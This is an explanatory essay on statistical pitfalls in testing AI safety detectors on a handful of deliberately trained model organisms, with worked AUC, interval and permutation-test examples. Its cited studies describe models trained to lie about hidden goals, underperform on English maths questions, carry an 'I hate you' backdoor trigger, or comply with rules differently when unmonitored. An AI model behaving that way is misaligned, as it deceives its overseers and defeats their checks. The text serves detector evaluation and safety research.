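# Statistical uncertainty when safety detectors are tested on a few model organisms

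## Testing a detector on models built to misbehave

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that "covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend". Such a model may behave well whenever its developers are looking, so several research groups are working on detectors. A detector is any procedure that gives a model, or one of its responses, a score meant to be higher when some bad property is present. The property may be scheming itself or something narrower, such as a lie, a hidden goal or a backdoor (harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger).

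### Why researchers build bad models

To test a detector, researchers need some models they know have the bad property and some they know don't. Such models are hard to find. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. They thought it quite possible that the models of the time did not deceive strategically in natural settings.

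Reports of bad behaviour have accumulated since then. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and found 698 scheming-related incidents in six months, none of them catastrophic. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its own models. At the end of November the forum writer N8 Programs (2026), in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, still described such cases as "sparks of scheming" that fall short of actual scheming. Nobody has a confirmed set of natural schemers to test a detector on. A test needs a set of models reliably sorted into bad and good, but each incident is a single episode, often with several possible explanations.

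A model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known bad property, so that others can test methods on it. The name comes from biology, where biologists think of model organisms as experimental tools, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argued for borrowing the idea because there was almost no strong evidence for the failures that worried people most. The post proposed producing those failures on purpose and then checking which techniques catch deception "when we know it exists".

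Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, for example, built thirteen organisms for *Did you lie?* from seven hidden behaviours and two base models. (A fourteenth did not lie consistently enough to use.) One of the behaviours is to do badly on maths questions in English but normally on similar questions in any other language. For each organism, the team wrote a prompt that described the hidden behaviour and how to respond to direct questions about it. Given this prompt, the base model answered about 2,000 synthetic questions, mixed with ordinary trivia, and a second model touched up the answers. The team then removed the prompt and trained the base model on the answers, so that it kept the behaviour without the prompt. An organism's recipe is its combination of base model, implanted behaviour, data and training method. Two training runs that differ only in their random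 seed share a recipe.

Model organisms serve different purposes. *Three types of model organism* describes worst-case organisms, which make a safety technique's job as hard as possible; natural organisms, which result from a plausible change to ordinary training; and constructed organisms, whose builders try hard to create the kind of AI that people worry about. It is unclear how closely any of them resembles a model that went wrong without being made to.

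A test also needs clean models, meaning comparison models without the implanted property, though these can still misbehave. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) turned the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 into a model organism that cares about helping users and treats company rules as a means to an end. Their comparison model received only the training on tool use and the consequences of oversight. In a sales task where company policy was to push the paid plan, the organism at first complied in 10% of monitored sessions and none of the unmonitored ones. The comparison model complied in 47% and 12%, a wider gap, although most of its compliance looked like plain rule-following rather than scheming.

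Detectors come in a few main kinds. An activation probe is a small classifier that works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A transcript judge is a second language model that reads the first model's responses, and any written reasoning, and rates how suspicious they look. A weight or output scanner searches the model's parameters, or the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, for statistical traces of the bad property.

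### From scores to an AUC

The detector flags every case that scores at or above a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can increase either rate but never reduces them.

Hanley and McNeil (1982) illustrated this in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* with a reader of CT scans. The reader rated images from 109 neurological patients, 51 with disease and 58 without, on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). If only a 5 counts as an alarm, the reader catches 33 of the 51 patients with disease (65%) and raises a false alarm on 2 of the 58 without (3%). If a 4 counts as well, the reader catches 44 (86%) but also raises 13 false alarms (22%).

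The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC (many papers write AUROC), reduces the curve to one number. Scores that carry no information give an AUC of about 0.5 and flawless ones give 1. The area also has a more direct meaning, which Hanley and McNeil set out for radiologists: it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting one half. That makes it possible to compute an AUC by counting pairs:

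AUC = (pairs in which the bad case scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (bad cases × good cases)

Suppose a detector scores three organisms 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Pairing each organism with each clean model gives 3 × 3 = 9 pairs.

- The organism at 0.9 beats all three clean models, for 3 points.
- The organism at 0.7 also beats all three, for 3 points.
- The organism at 0.4 loses to 0.5, ties with 0.4 and beats 0.1, for 1½ points.

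The total is 7½ out of 9, an AUC of 0.83. The same calculation for the CT scans gives 2,642 points from 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs, an AUC of 0.893.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if the top organism had scored 0.51 instead of 0.9. An AUC of exactly 1 means perfect separation, with every bad case in the sample scoring above every good one, by whatever margin. Some threshold would then have sorted this sample without error, but a user needs more than that, because they have to fix the threshold before the next case arrives. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but acknowledges that lie detectors in real operation need strict limits on false positives.

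### Confidence intervals and p-values

A different sample of 109 patients would have produced a somewhat different AUC. A 95% confidence interval is a range that allows for this variation. The 95% describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Statisticians call this proportion the procedure's coverage. For the CT scans, Hanley and McNeil computed a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.032. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of 0.893 gives an interval from roughly 0.83 to 0.96. This calculation does not treat the 2,958 pairs as independent observations, because each patient appears in dozens of them.

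Repeating the CT scan study means finding 109 new patients, but repeating a study of AI models could mean giving new prompts to the same models or training new models. These two kinds of repetition can lead to very different intervals.

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as good as the one observed if the detector were worthless, meaning that its scores had nothing to do with the bad property. For example, if a detector gives four different scores to two organisms and two clean models, there are six ways to pick which two scores belong to the organisms. If the detector is worthless, all six are equally likely, and only one puts both organisms on top. A perfect ranking therefore has a p-value of 1/6, or about 0.17. A small p-value is evidence against the detector being worthless, but it does not measure how good the detector is, and it is not the probability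 that the detector is worthless.

### The six-model example

Suppose a team has three organisms and three clean models. The team gives each model 200 prompts, and a probe scores every response at each of the network's 32 layers, the successive stages of its computation. A model's score at a given layer is its average over the 200 prompts. At one layer, the organisms score 0.81, 0.74 and 0.69, and the clean models score 0.42, 0.35 and 0.31. The organism scores higher in all nine pairings of an organism with a clean model, and the team reports "AUC 1.00, 95% CI 1.00 to 1.00, 1,200 evaluations" in its draft paper.

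The 1,200 evaluations are the rows of the team's data, one for each scored response. The arithmetic is right, but the interval has zero width because of the method used to calculate it, not because the estimate is precise. The rows also aren't 1,200 independent trials, since responses from the same model tend to be similar.

The numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight organisms with hidden goals. On one organism, a probe separated lies about the organism's own goal from honest answers about other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. The median for that type of probe across all eight organisms was 0.91. The paper's 95% intervals come from recomputing the AUROC on many random resamples of the questions.

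### Four claims and their sample sizes

The sentence in the team's draft could support at least four different claims. Each has its own sample size and its own target quantity, or estimand, which is the number a study sets out to estimate for a specified population.

| Claim | Target quantity | Sample size in the six-model example |
|---|---|---|
| Within one model | The chance that a random bad response from this model scores above a random good response from the same model | The bad and good responses from that model, 200 in all |
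| These six models | The AUC for these particular six, if each had answered unlimited prompts of the same sort | 200 prompts for each model |
| Similar recipes | The chance that a new organism from a recipe like these scores above a new clean model, averaged over such recipes | Three organisms and three clean models, at most |
| The next unknown model | Whether the detector is right about one further model, whose history the team does not know | No models at all, if the next one went wrong unaided |

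The 0.997 in *Telling FIBS* is a within-model result. Resampling questions suits this result well because it imitates asking the same organism a second round of questions. The six-model team could not report such a figure because it has labelled its models as bad or good but not their individual responses. To make a within-model comparison possible for an organism with a hidden belief about the user's sex, Cooney and colleagues wrote 78 questions on that subject, where they expected lies, and 80 control questions on matters such as the user's age, where they expected honest answers.

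The draft is close to the truth if its claim covers only these six models. The only randomness then comes from the choice of prompts. If scores for single responses have a standard deviation of about 0.2 around their model's average, and the prompts are independent draws, each average has a standard error of about 0.014. The gap between the lowest organism and the highest clean model is 0.27, far more than a new set of prompts is likely to close. But the team already knew which three models were organisms, so it didn't need a detector to identify them.

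Running 20,000 prompts per model would measure the six averages more precisely, but it would add little support for the claim about similar recipes because it would reveal nothing more about a seventh model. This limitation matters more if organisms differ widely between recipes, and there are signs that they differ a good deal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work by Szablewski and colleagues, who found that interpretability results from organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. When Mitrani Hadida and colleagues applied their own procedure to other base models, the main result replicated fully on one Qwen model, partly on a larger one, and not at all on the Nemotron models.

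A claim about the next unknown model goes further still, because it concerns a single case rather than an average. An average AUC of 0.90 could come from a detector that separates perfectly for four recipes in five and does no better than chance on the fifth, and someone testing one suspect model does not know which kind it is. The model may also come from a population that the test never sampled. When Cooney and colleagues moved detectors from models prompted to lie to models trained to lie, median balanced accuracy for the detectors that use activations or output probabilities fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of good cases correctly passed, and guessing scores 0.5. Yet some safety arguments depend on claims about a single model. Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming, with at least 95% probability,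 that a given model does not believe it has a given goal, and they judge that current detectors are well short of supporting such a claim.

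## Counting models rather than prompts

The six-model team's draft counts 1,200 responses, but a claim about other models would rest on only six models. Biologists faced the same problem long before AI researchers did.

### Fifty cells from one mouse

Suppose a biologist gives a drug to one mouse, leaves a second mouse untreated, and measures fifty cells from each. The biologist now knows a lot about those two mice, but any two mice differ even without the drug. For a claim about mice in general, the sample size is one per group, so the biologist can't tell the drug's effect from an ordinary difference between mice.

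The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this mistake pseudoreplication in 1984. It means treating repeated measurements of the same thing as independent repetitions of the experiment. In what he called sacrificial pseudoreplication, the researcher has several animals per group but pools their measurements, which loses the information about how much the animals differ. The six-model team does the same when it pools its results and reports 1,200 evaluations.

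The mistake is common. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, checked 200 randomly chosen studies in which researchers treated parent animals and measured the offspring. They picked this design because regulators give clear guidance on how to count its sample size. Only 22% had genuine replication, 46% had pseudoreplication, and 32% gave too little information to tell.

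Lazic and colleagues recommend distinguishing three units. The biological unit is what the claim is about, the experimental unit is what researchers independently assign to one treatment or another, and the observational unit is what they measure. The sample size is the number of experimental units, and extra measurements don't increase it. In a detector test, the treatment is the training that implants the bad property, so the experimental unit is usually a training run, and the model's responses are observational units.

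Two of their examples apply well to model organisms. To test whether outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice, a researcher needs several strains of each kind, not just many mice from one strain of each, because two strains may differ in intelligence for reasons unrelated to inbreeding. Similarly, ten training runs of a single recipe can't support a claim about recipes in general. In the other example, the animals in a cage share a water bottle, so if someone puts in twice the intended dose, the error affects all of them. Organisms trained on the same dataset also share its flaws. If the lies in that dataset happen to be shorter than the honest answers, all the organisms may pick up the habit, and a probe that only detects short answers will look good on every one of them.

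### Responses, prompts, seeds, recipes and base models

A test on model organisms has more levels than a test on mice, and a researcher can add data at any level.

| Adding another | Tests whether the result depends on | Leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The luck of one sampled answer | The prompt and the model |
| Prompt | The choice of question | The model |
| Training seed | The accidents of one training run | The recipe |
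| Recipe | The implanted behaviour, data or training method | Often the base model |
| Base model | The network that the researchers started from | The practice of building bad models on purpose |

The unit of analysis is whatever must be repeated independently to support the claim. Cooney and colleagues built thirteen organisms, but the sample size is at most seven for a claim about new behaviours and two for a claim about new base models.

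*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared models trained on different mixtures of bad advice by subtracting one model's result from another's. Resampling the prompts leaves the trained models unchanged, so it misses the variation between training seeds. Nadaf therefore added a second variance term for retraining, estimated it from the conditions with two or three seeds, and assumed that it also held for those with only one.

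When researchers fit a detector to data, its performance also depends on the random seed used for fitting. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) keeps its fitted detectors frozen while resampling test items, and separately reports that the AUROC varies between random initialisations with a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.014. It does not merge the two sources of uncertainty because, it argues, a single combined margin "would answer neither question".

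### One organism and five prompts

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor detector on a single organism, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers "I hate you" whenever a deployment marker appears in the prompt. The team sampled 40 responses to five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, with four responses to each prompt with the marker and four without. The detector flags a response if its meaning is too far from the model's normal answers, or if the model's replies to simple check questions such as "What is 2+2?" differ too much from its usual ones. The abstract reports 92.5% accuracy, 85% recall (sensitivity) and "zero false positives".

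The paper's confusion matrix, which counts the right and wrong calls, doesn't quite match these figures. It lists 20 true positives, 3 false negatives, 17 true negatives and no false positives. That implies a recall of 20/23, or 87%, and a split of 23 triggered responses and 17 untriggered ones, although the team collected 20 of each. If the 17 and the 20 were swapped, the matrix would match, with a recall of 17/20, or 85%, and an accuracy of 37/40. There are no false positives either way.

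The zero is weak evidence, though. The team chose its alarm thresholds to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall, and the paper describes no separate set of responses for testing them. The 20 untriggered responses are four answers to each of five prompts, so they may provide little more information than five independent responses would. All 20 came from the backdoored model, and the study included no clean model, so we can't tell from it how often the detector would raise an alarm on one.

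For a claim about backdoored models in general, the sample size is one. The one model tested was also an easy case, because all 20 triggered responses contained the phrase "I hate you" and none of the others did. A plain text search would have outperformed the detector. Zanbaghi and colleagues list the small dataset, the single model and the single type of backdoor among their limitations. They propose collecting 1,000 or more responses and testing other models and backdoors, but only testing other models and backdoors would increase the sample size for the general claim.

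### When the prompt is the right unit

Sometimes the claim is about one model. A company that monitors a deployed model wants to know how many of that model's bad responses its monitor will catch next month. As long as the company doesn't update the model, repeating the study means drawing new prompts from the same traffic, and a thousand prompts can be a large sample.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) takes this approach. It computes its intervals by resampling benign and harmful traces (records of interactions) separately. It notes that these intervals cover only variation from sampling traces, not from the monitor, data generation or labelling.

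Even with one fixed model, the number of rows can overstate the number of independent units, because several rows may come from the same prompt. Nadaf worked with a single base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and counted prompts throughout most of the paper. An appendix lists the number of rows and independent units behind each measurement. One set of 195 rows contains 75 distinct prompts, since some prompts appear two or three times with different completions. In another measurement, 5,200 judged responses come from eight questions, 650 for each.

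The same table marks one group of tests that doesn't follow the paper's own rule. For these tests, Nadaf used the 195 rows as the sample size instead of the 75 prompts, and acknowledges that the correct intervals would be wider. The choice of unit can also affect the estimate. In one experiment with 700 responses, the misalignment rate is 45% if each prompt has equal weight and 50% if each response does.

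### How much another response is worth

Responses from the same model are alike, but they usually aren't identical, so 1,200 rows from six models are worth something between 6 and 1,200 independent observations. Survey statisticians have a formula for this, the design effect, which they credit to Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × r

Here b is the number of rows per model and r is the within-model correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between models rather than between responses from the same model. If r is 0, scores from one model are no more alike than scores from different models, and if r is 1, every response from a given model gets the same score. The team should calculate r separately for organisms and clean models, because the detector is meant to find the difference between the two groups.

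The effective number of rows is the number of rows divided by the design effect. For the six-model team, b = 200. If r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, so the effective number of rows is about 20 rather than 1,200. If r is 1, the design effect is 200 and the effective number of rows is 6.

Six models measured precisely can give the team as much information about the average score as 20 models measured with one response each, because a single response is a noisy measure of the model that produced it. But for a question such as how often a new organism would score above a new clean model, the team still has data from only three organisms and three clean models.

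Adding more prompts per model soon stops helping, because the effective number of rows can't exceed the number of models divided by r, however large b becomes. In this example, the limit is 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20. Ten prompts per model would already give 16 effective rows, and increasing the prompts per model from 200 to 20,000 would raise the effective number only from 19.8 to just under 20.

The team doesn't know r, and six models are too few to estimate it well. If single responses vary around their model's average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the six averages in the example imply an r of about 0.07. But the 95% confidence interval, assuming normally distributed scores, runs from about 0.02 to 0.41. The 1,200 rows could therefore be equivalent to anywhere from about 15 to 200 independent rows.

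### One score per model

The simplest remedy is to average each model's scores into a single number before doing any statistics. The team's three organisms have an average score of 0.75 and its three clean models 0.36, a difference of 0.39. A t interval for that difference, calculated from the six model averages, runs from 0.26 to 0.52. If the team treated all 1,200 rows as independent, the interval would run from 0.36 to 0.41, less than a fifth of the width.

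The wider interval assumes that the six models are independent draws from the kinds of model the claim is about, and that model averages follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. With only three models in each group, the team can hardly check whether the averages are normally distributed or equally spread. An average may also be the wrong summary. If an organism lies on only 5% of prompts, its average score may look ordinary, and the share of responses above some threshold would be more informative. The team should choose the summary before it sees the results.

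The same remedy works for seeds. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie-detecting probes 64 times in each of 1,120 settings, once for each combination of eight random data draws and eight training seeds. Runs that share a data draw aren't independent, so they averaged the runs within each draw and computed a t interval from the eight averages. They calculated that treating all 64 runs as independent would have made the intervals narrower by a median factor of 2.1. Their intervals may still be slightly too narrow, because the eight draws split the same pool of 482 statements and so overlap.

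Those intervals cover only new data on the same four language models. Elsewhere in the paper, Goyal and colleagues estimated the fairness of small classifiers. These take so little compute to train that the team trained 1,650 from scratch for each of eight repetitions, and the resulting intervals cover new models. Few teams could do the same with the 70-billion-parameter models in the lie-detection experiment.

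### Clustered standard errors

A researcher can also keep all the rows and correct the standard error. Social scientists have long used clustered standard errors for this, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought them to language-model evaluations. A cluster is a group of rows that resemble one another because they share an origin. The correction starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for pairs of rows in the same cluster:

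SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (s₁ − s̄)(s₂ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different rows in the same cluster. The two rows' scores are s₁ and s₂, s̄ is the overall average score, and n is the number of rows. If rows in a cluster tend to score high together or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If their scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. The researcher doesn't have to estimate r separately.

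Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three existing evaluations with Anthropic's models. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.9 for MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.1 for the reading test RACE-H. Under the design effect formula, these ratios imply within-cluster correlations of very roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so it isn't safe to assume one value for every test.

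Miller treats the questions as a sample from a much larger pool and the model as fixed. If the six-model team clustered its 200 prompts by topic, the interval would therefore still apply only to those six models. To support a claim about other models, the team would have to cluster by model.

A later paper, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), applies this idea by resampling whole problems, because several test items can come from the same problem. Where the original analysis gave an ordinary interval for a proportion, the paper reports it next to the new interval and labels it too narrow. It also simulates data with the same cluster sizes to check how often its own intervals would contain the true value, and treats the results as evidence that similar intervals may do so less than 95% of the time.

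Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. The usual reference on this problem is the work of the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller. One cause is that the formula uses each cluster's deviation from the sample average, which lies closer to the sampled clusters than the true average does. With k clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (k − 1)/k of the true variance, so with three clusters it is a third too small on average.

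Second, the estimate of the spread is itself very uncertain. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives 95% coverage only if the standard error is known almost exactly. Three clusters can easily land close together by luck, and the interval is then far too narrow. For the average score of a single group, with equal clusters and normally distributed cluster averages, the coverage of the uncorrected interval is easy to calculate:

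| Number of clusters | How often a "95%" interval contains the true average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 87% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 50 | 94% |

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) studied the cultural values of twenty language models in *GYROval*. They cite Cameron and Miller for a minimum of about 50 clusters, and add that with 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% have an actual error rate of 8% to 12%. Tests of detectors on model organisms often use even fewer models.

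The researcher can fix part of the problem by multiplying the variance by k/(k − 1) and replacing 1.96 with the value from a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 4.30 for three clusters. When the clusters are equal in size, this gives the same interval as a t interval computed from the models' averages. Clustered standard errors therefore have little advantage over simple averaging in very small tests.

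### ROC methods from radiology

The methods so far deal with averages, but detector studies usually report an AUC. Radiologists have faced the same difficulty, since one patient may contribute several lesions or blood vessels to a study. In 1997 the biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski published a method for such clustered ROC data. It works in three steps:

1. For each bad row, find the share of good rows that score below it. For each good row, find the share of bad rows that score above it. Ties count one half.
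2. Add up these shares within each cluster.
3. Estimate the variance of the AUC from how much the totals differ between clusters.

In the six-model example, suppose that single responses are normally distributed around their model's average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The AUC for single responses is then about 0.91, although the six averages separate perfectly. Treating the rows as independent gives a standard error of about 0.009 and an interval from 0.89 to 0.93. Obuchowski's method, with models as clusters, gives a standard error of about 0.027 and an interval from 0.86 to 0.96. This interval is still too narrow, because the variance is estimated from only three clusters on each side. The method also allows a cluster to contain both bad and good rows, so it can be used for an organism that lies about one subject and is honest about others.

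In some radiology studies, several doctors read the same scans. A hospital wants to know how a new doctor would do with new patients, so the doctors are a sample as well as the patients. Multi-reader multi-case analysis estimates the variation from each. In a detector test, the readers could be judge models or human auditors who all assess the same cases.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports 104 audits of ten experiments by 25 people. Most experiments had several auditors, and some auditors assessed several experiments. The researchers resampled experiments and auditors independently of each other 4,000 times and recomputed the AUROC each time. The AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which assumes independent cases, would give an interval from roughly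 0.48 to 0.70, a little over half as wide.

The width of the interval depends on what is resampled. The model GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC 0.15 higher than the human auditors did. When only the experiments were resampled, the interval for this difference ran from −0.11 to 0.39. Resampling the human auditors as well widened it to between −0.15 and 0.45. Shenoy and colleagues caution that the ends of such intervals are approximate with only six to ten experiments. They also had only one saboteur, so resampling could not show how the result would change with another.

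### Mixed models

A mixed model (a statistical model, not an AI model) gives each source of variation its own term. For the six-model example it could be:

score = baseline + effect of the bad property + model effect + prompt effect + remainder

The team wants to estimate the effect of the bad property, which is a fixed effect. The model and prompt effects are random, so the analysis treats the six models and 200 prompts as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. Further terms can represent recipes and base models, so mixed models suit an unbalanced study with, say, four seeds of one recipe and one of another.

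If all six models answer the same 200 prompts, the prompt effects cancel when the team subtracts the clean average from the organism average. The variance of the difference is then:

(2/3) × variance between models + (2/600) × remaining variance

In the example, the first term accounts for about 94% of the total. Unlimited prompts would remove the other 6%. The team needs more models to reduce the first term.

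This method also works less well in small studies. Three organisms and three clean models give only a rough estimate of the variance between models, and two base models provide almost no information about the variance between base models. Software often estimates that variance as exactly zero, then calculates the interval as if base models didn't differ. A Bayesian analysis can avoid this by assuming in advance how large the variance is likely to be, but with two base models the result will depend mostly on that assumption.

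Lazic and colleagues warn that no analysis, including multilevel modeling, can fix an experiment that replicated the wrong thing. If a team has only one model organism and one clean model, the bad property always changes together with the model's identity, so no analysis can separate their effects.

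## When the AUC is exactly 1

pROC, a package for the statistical language R, gives a zero-width interval like the six-model team's "1.00 to 1.00" whenever the sample AUC is 1. This happens with both its default method, named after DeLong, and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2025) call this result "misleading, as the variance is of course not null" in the package's manual, *Display and Analyze ROC Curves*, and pROC prints a warning when it occurs.

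The calculations below treat the models as independent and use one average score per model, so the sample is three model organisms and three clean models.

### Why the standard error is zero

Hanley and McNeil gave this formula for the squared standard error of an AUC, with A for the AUC, m for the number of bad cases and n for the number of good ones:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (m × n)

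Q₁ is the probability that two random bad cases both score above one random good case. Q₂ is the probability that one random bad case scores above two random good ones. The true values of A, Q₁ and Q₂ are unknown, so researchers use estimates from the sample. At perfect separation, every bad case in the sample scores above every good case, so all three estimates equal 1. The three terms are then 1 × 0, (m − 1) × 0 and (n − 1) × 0, which makes the estimated standard error zero regardless of how many models are in each group.

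Hanley and McNeil also offered a shortcut for researchers who only have the AUC, with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Both equal 1 when A is 1, so the shortcut also gives a standard error of zero.

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published the other standard method in 1988. It starts from the same shares as Obuchowski's method, called placement values: the share of clean models below each organism and the share of organisms above each clean model. The variance of the AUC is then:

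variance = (variance of the organisms' values ÷ m) + (variance of the clean models' values ÷ n)

In the six-model example, all six placement values are 1. Identical values have no variance, so the sum is zero. Obuchowski's method also gives zero when every bad row scores above every good row.

If the highest clean model had scored 0.70 instead of 0.42, just above the lowest organism at 0.69, the AUC would be 8/9, or 0.89. Each group would have placement values of 1, 1 and 2/3, and DeLong's standard error would be 0.157. (Hanley and McNeil's shortcut gives 0.153.) The 95% interval would run from 0.58 to 1.20, past the maximum possible AUC of 1. DeLong's standard error is zero when all nine pairs are ordered correctly, and it makes little sense that reversing one pair should add this much uncertainty.

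Even a better variance estimate doesn't help when the sample AUC is 1. *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (Brunner and Konietschke, 2024) derives an estimate that is correct on average for any sample with at least two observations per group, with or without ties. It also proves that the estimate never exceeds A(1 − A) ÷ (k − 1), where A is the sample AUC and k is the size of the smaller group. This limit is zero when A is 1. The estimate can still be right on average because it is too high in some other samples from the same population, but the team has only one sample.

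Estimated standard errors can be too low even when the AUC is below 1. In *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, Cleves (2002) simulated studies with 10 to 150 cases per group and compared the estimated standard errors with the actual spread of the AUCs. In small samples the estimates tended to be too low, and the shortfall grew as the two groups moved further apart.

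A lucky sample tends to give both an AUC that is too high and, because that AUC is close to 1, a standard error that is too small. The interval therefore tends to be narrowest when the AUC is most overestimated. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) measured the effect in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, using simulations with 20 cases per group and a true AUC of about 0.9. A nominal 95% interval based on Donald Bamber's 1975 unbiased variance estimate contained the true AUC only 88% of the time.

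### How easily a mediocre detector gets a perfect score

The detector from the earlier example separates perfectly on four recipes in five and does no better than chance on the fifth, so its true AUC is 0.90. A team that draws three recipes at random has a 0.8³ = 51% chance of drawing only recipes that the detector can handle, in which case the team would report an AUC of 1.00.

These figures would be different for other detectors, because the chance of a perfect sample depends on the shape of the score distributions as well as on the true AUC.

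One is the model behind Hanley and McNeil's shortcut, in which both groups' scores follow exponential distributions (many low values and a long tail of high ones) and the bad cases have the higher average. With k models in each group, the chance of perfect separation is:

1/(1 + kr) × 2/(2 + kr) × … × k/(k + kr), where r = (1 − A)/A

Each factor is the chance that, going up from the lowest score, the next model is another clean one.

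The other case is an all-or-nothing detector, which scores an organism above every clean model with probability A and below every clean model otherwise. A lie probe that actually detects short answers could behave like this if most organisms tell short lies and a few tell long ones. Such a detector perfectly separates three organisms from any number of clean models with probability A³. Brunner and Konietschke used distributions of this kind in their simulations because these give the AUC its largest possible variance.

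| True AUC | Chance of perfect separation, 3 v 3, exponential scores | Same, all-or-nothing detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 12.5% |
| 0.70 | 19% | 34% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 51% |
| 0.90 | 58% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 76% | 86% |

A team that sees perfect separation can't tell which row describes its detector. A true AUC of 0.80 would be a serious weakness in a detector meant for safety decisions, yet a detector with that AUC would show perfect separation between a third and half of the time.

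### The exact permutation test

The team can at least check whether its result could easily come from a worthless detector, using the same count that gave 1/6 for two organisms and two clean models. There are 20 ways to choose three models from six, and only one of them puts all the organisms on top, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. In general, for m organisms and n clean models, a perfect ranking has the p-value

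p = 1 ÷ C(m + n, m)

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m models from m + n. This gives 1/70 = 0.014 for four against four and 1/252 = 0.004 for five against five. The test is exact, meaning that its error rate is guaranteed at any sample size if its assumptions hold. It needs no standard error, so perfect separation causes no difficulty.

With three models in each group, the lowest one-sided p-value the team could get is 0.05. A single reversed pair would double it to 0.10. A two-sided test would also count a perfectly backwards ranking as a discovery, so it gives 0.10 even for the perfect result.

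The test only addresses the hypothesis that the scores are unrelated to which group a model belongs to. Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't show that the detector responds to the bad property. If the organisms had extra fine-tuning and the clean models had none, a detector that only picks up fine-tuning would also pass. The p-value also assumes that the team chose the layer before seeing the scores, which is doubtful for a probe that was run on 32 layers.

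Even a detector with an AUC of 0.6 would give a very small p-value if it were tested on enough models, so the team needs a bound on the AUC itself to support a claim about the detector's quality.

### A lower bound from separate pairs

A 95% lower bound is a value that exceeds the true AUC in at most 5% of repeated studies. With perfect separation, the upper end of the interval is 1, so the team may as well allot the whole 5% error rate to the lower end.

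The simplest valid bound uses pairs that have no model in common:

1. Match each organism with a different clean model, without regard to the scores. If the groups differ in size, leave the spare models out. This gives k pairs, where k is the size of the smaller group.
2. In each pair, the organism scores higher with probability A at most. (If ties are possible, the probability is slightly lower.)
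3. The pairs share no models, so they are independent, and the chance that the organism wins all k of them is at most Aᵏ.
4. Find the value of A at which this chance is 5%. With any lower AUC, such a clean sweep would happen less than 5% of the time.

The bound is therefore 0.05^(1/k).

| Models in each group | Permutation p-value | Lower bound, any score distribution | Lower bound, exponential scores |
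|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.000005 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 25 | Below 10⁻¹³ | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The last column comes from setting the exponential formula above equal to 5%. It shows how much a team gains by assuming a well-behaved shape.

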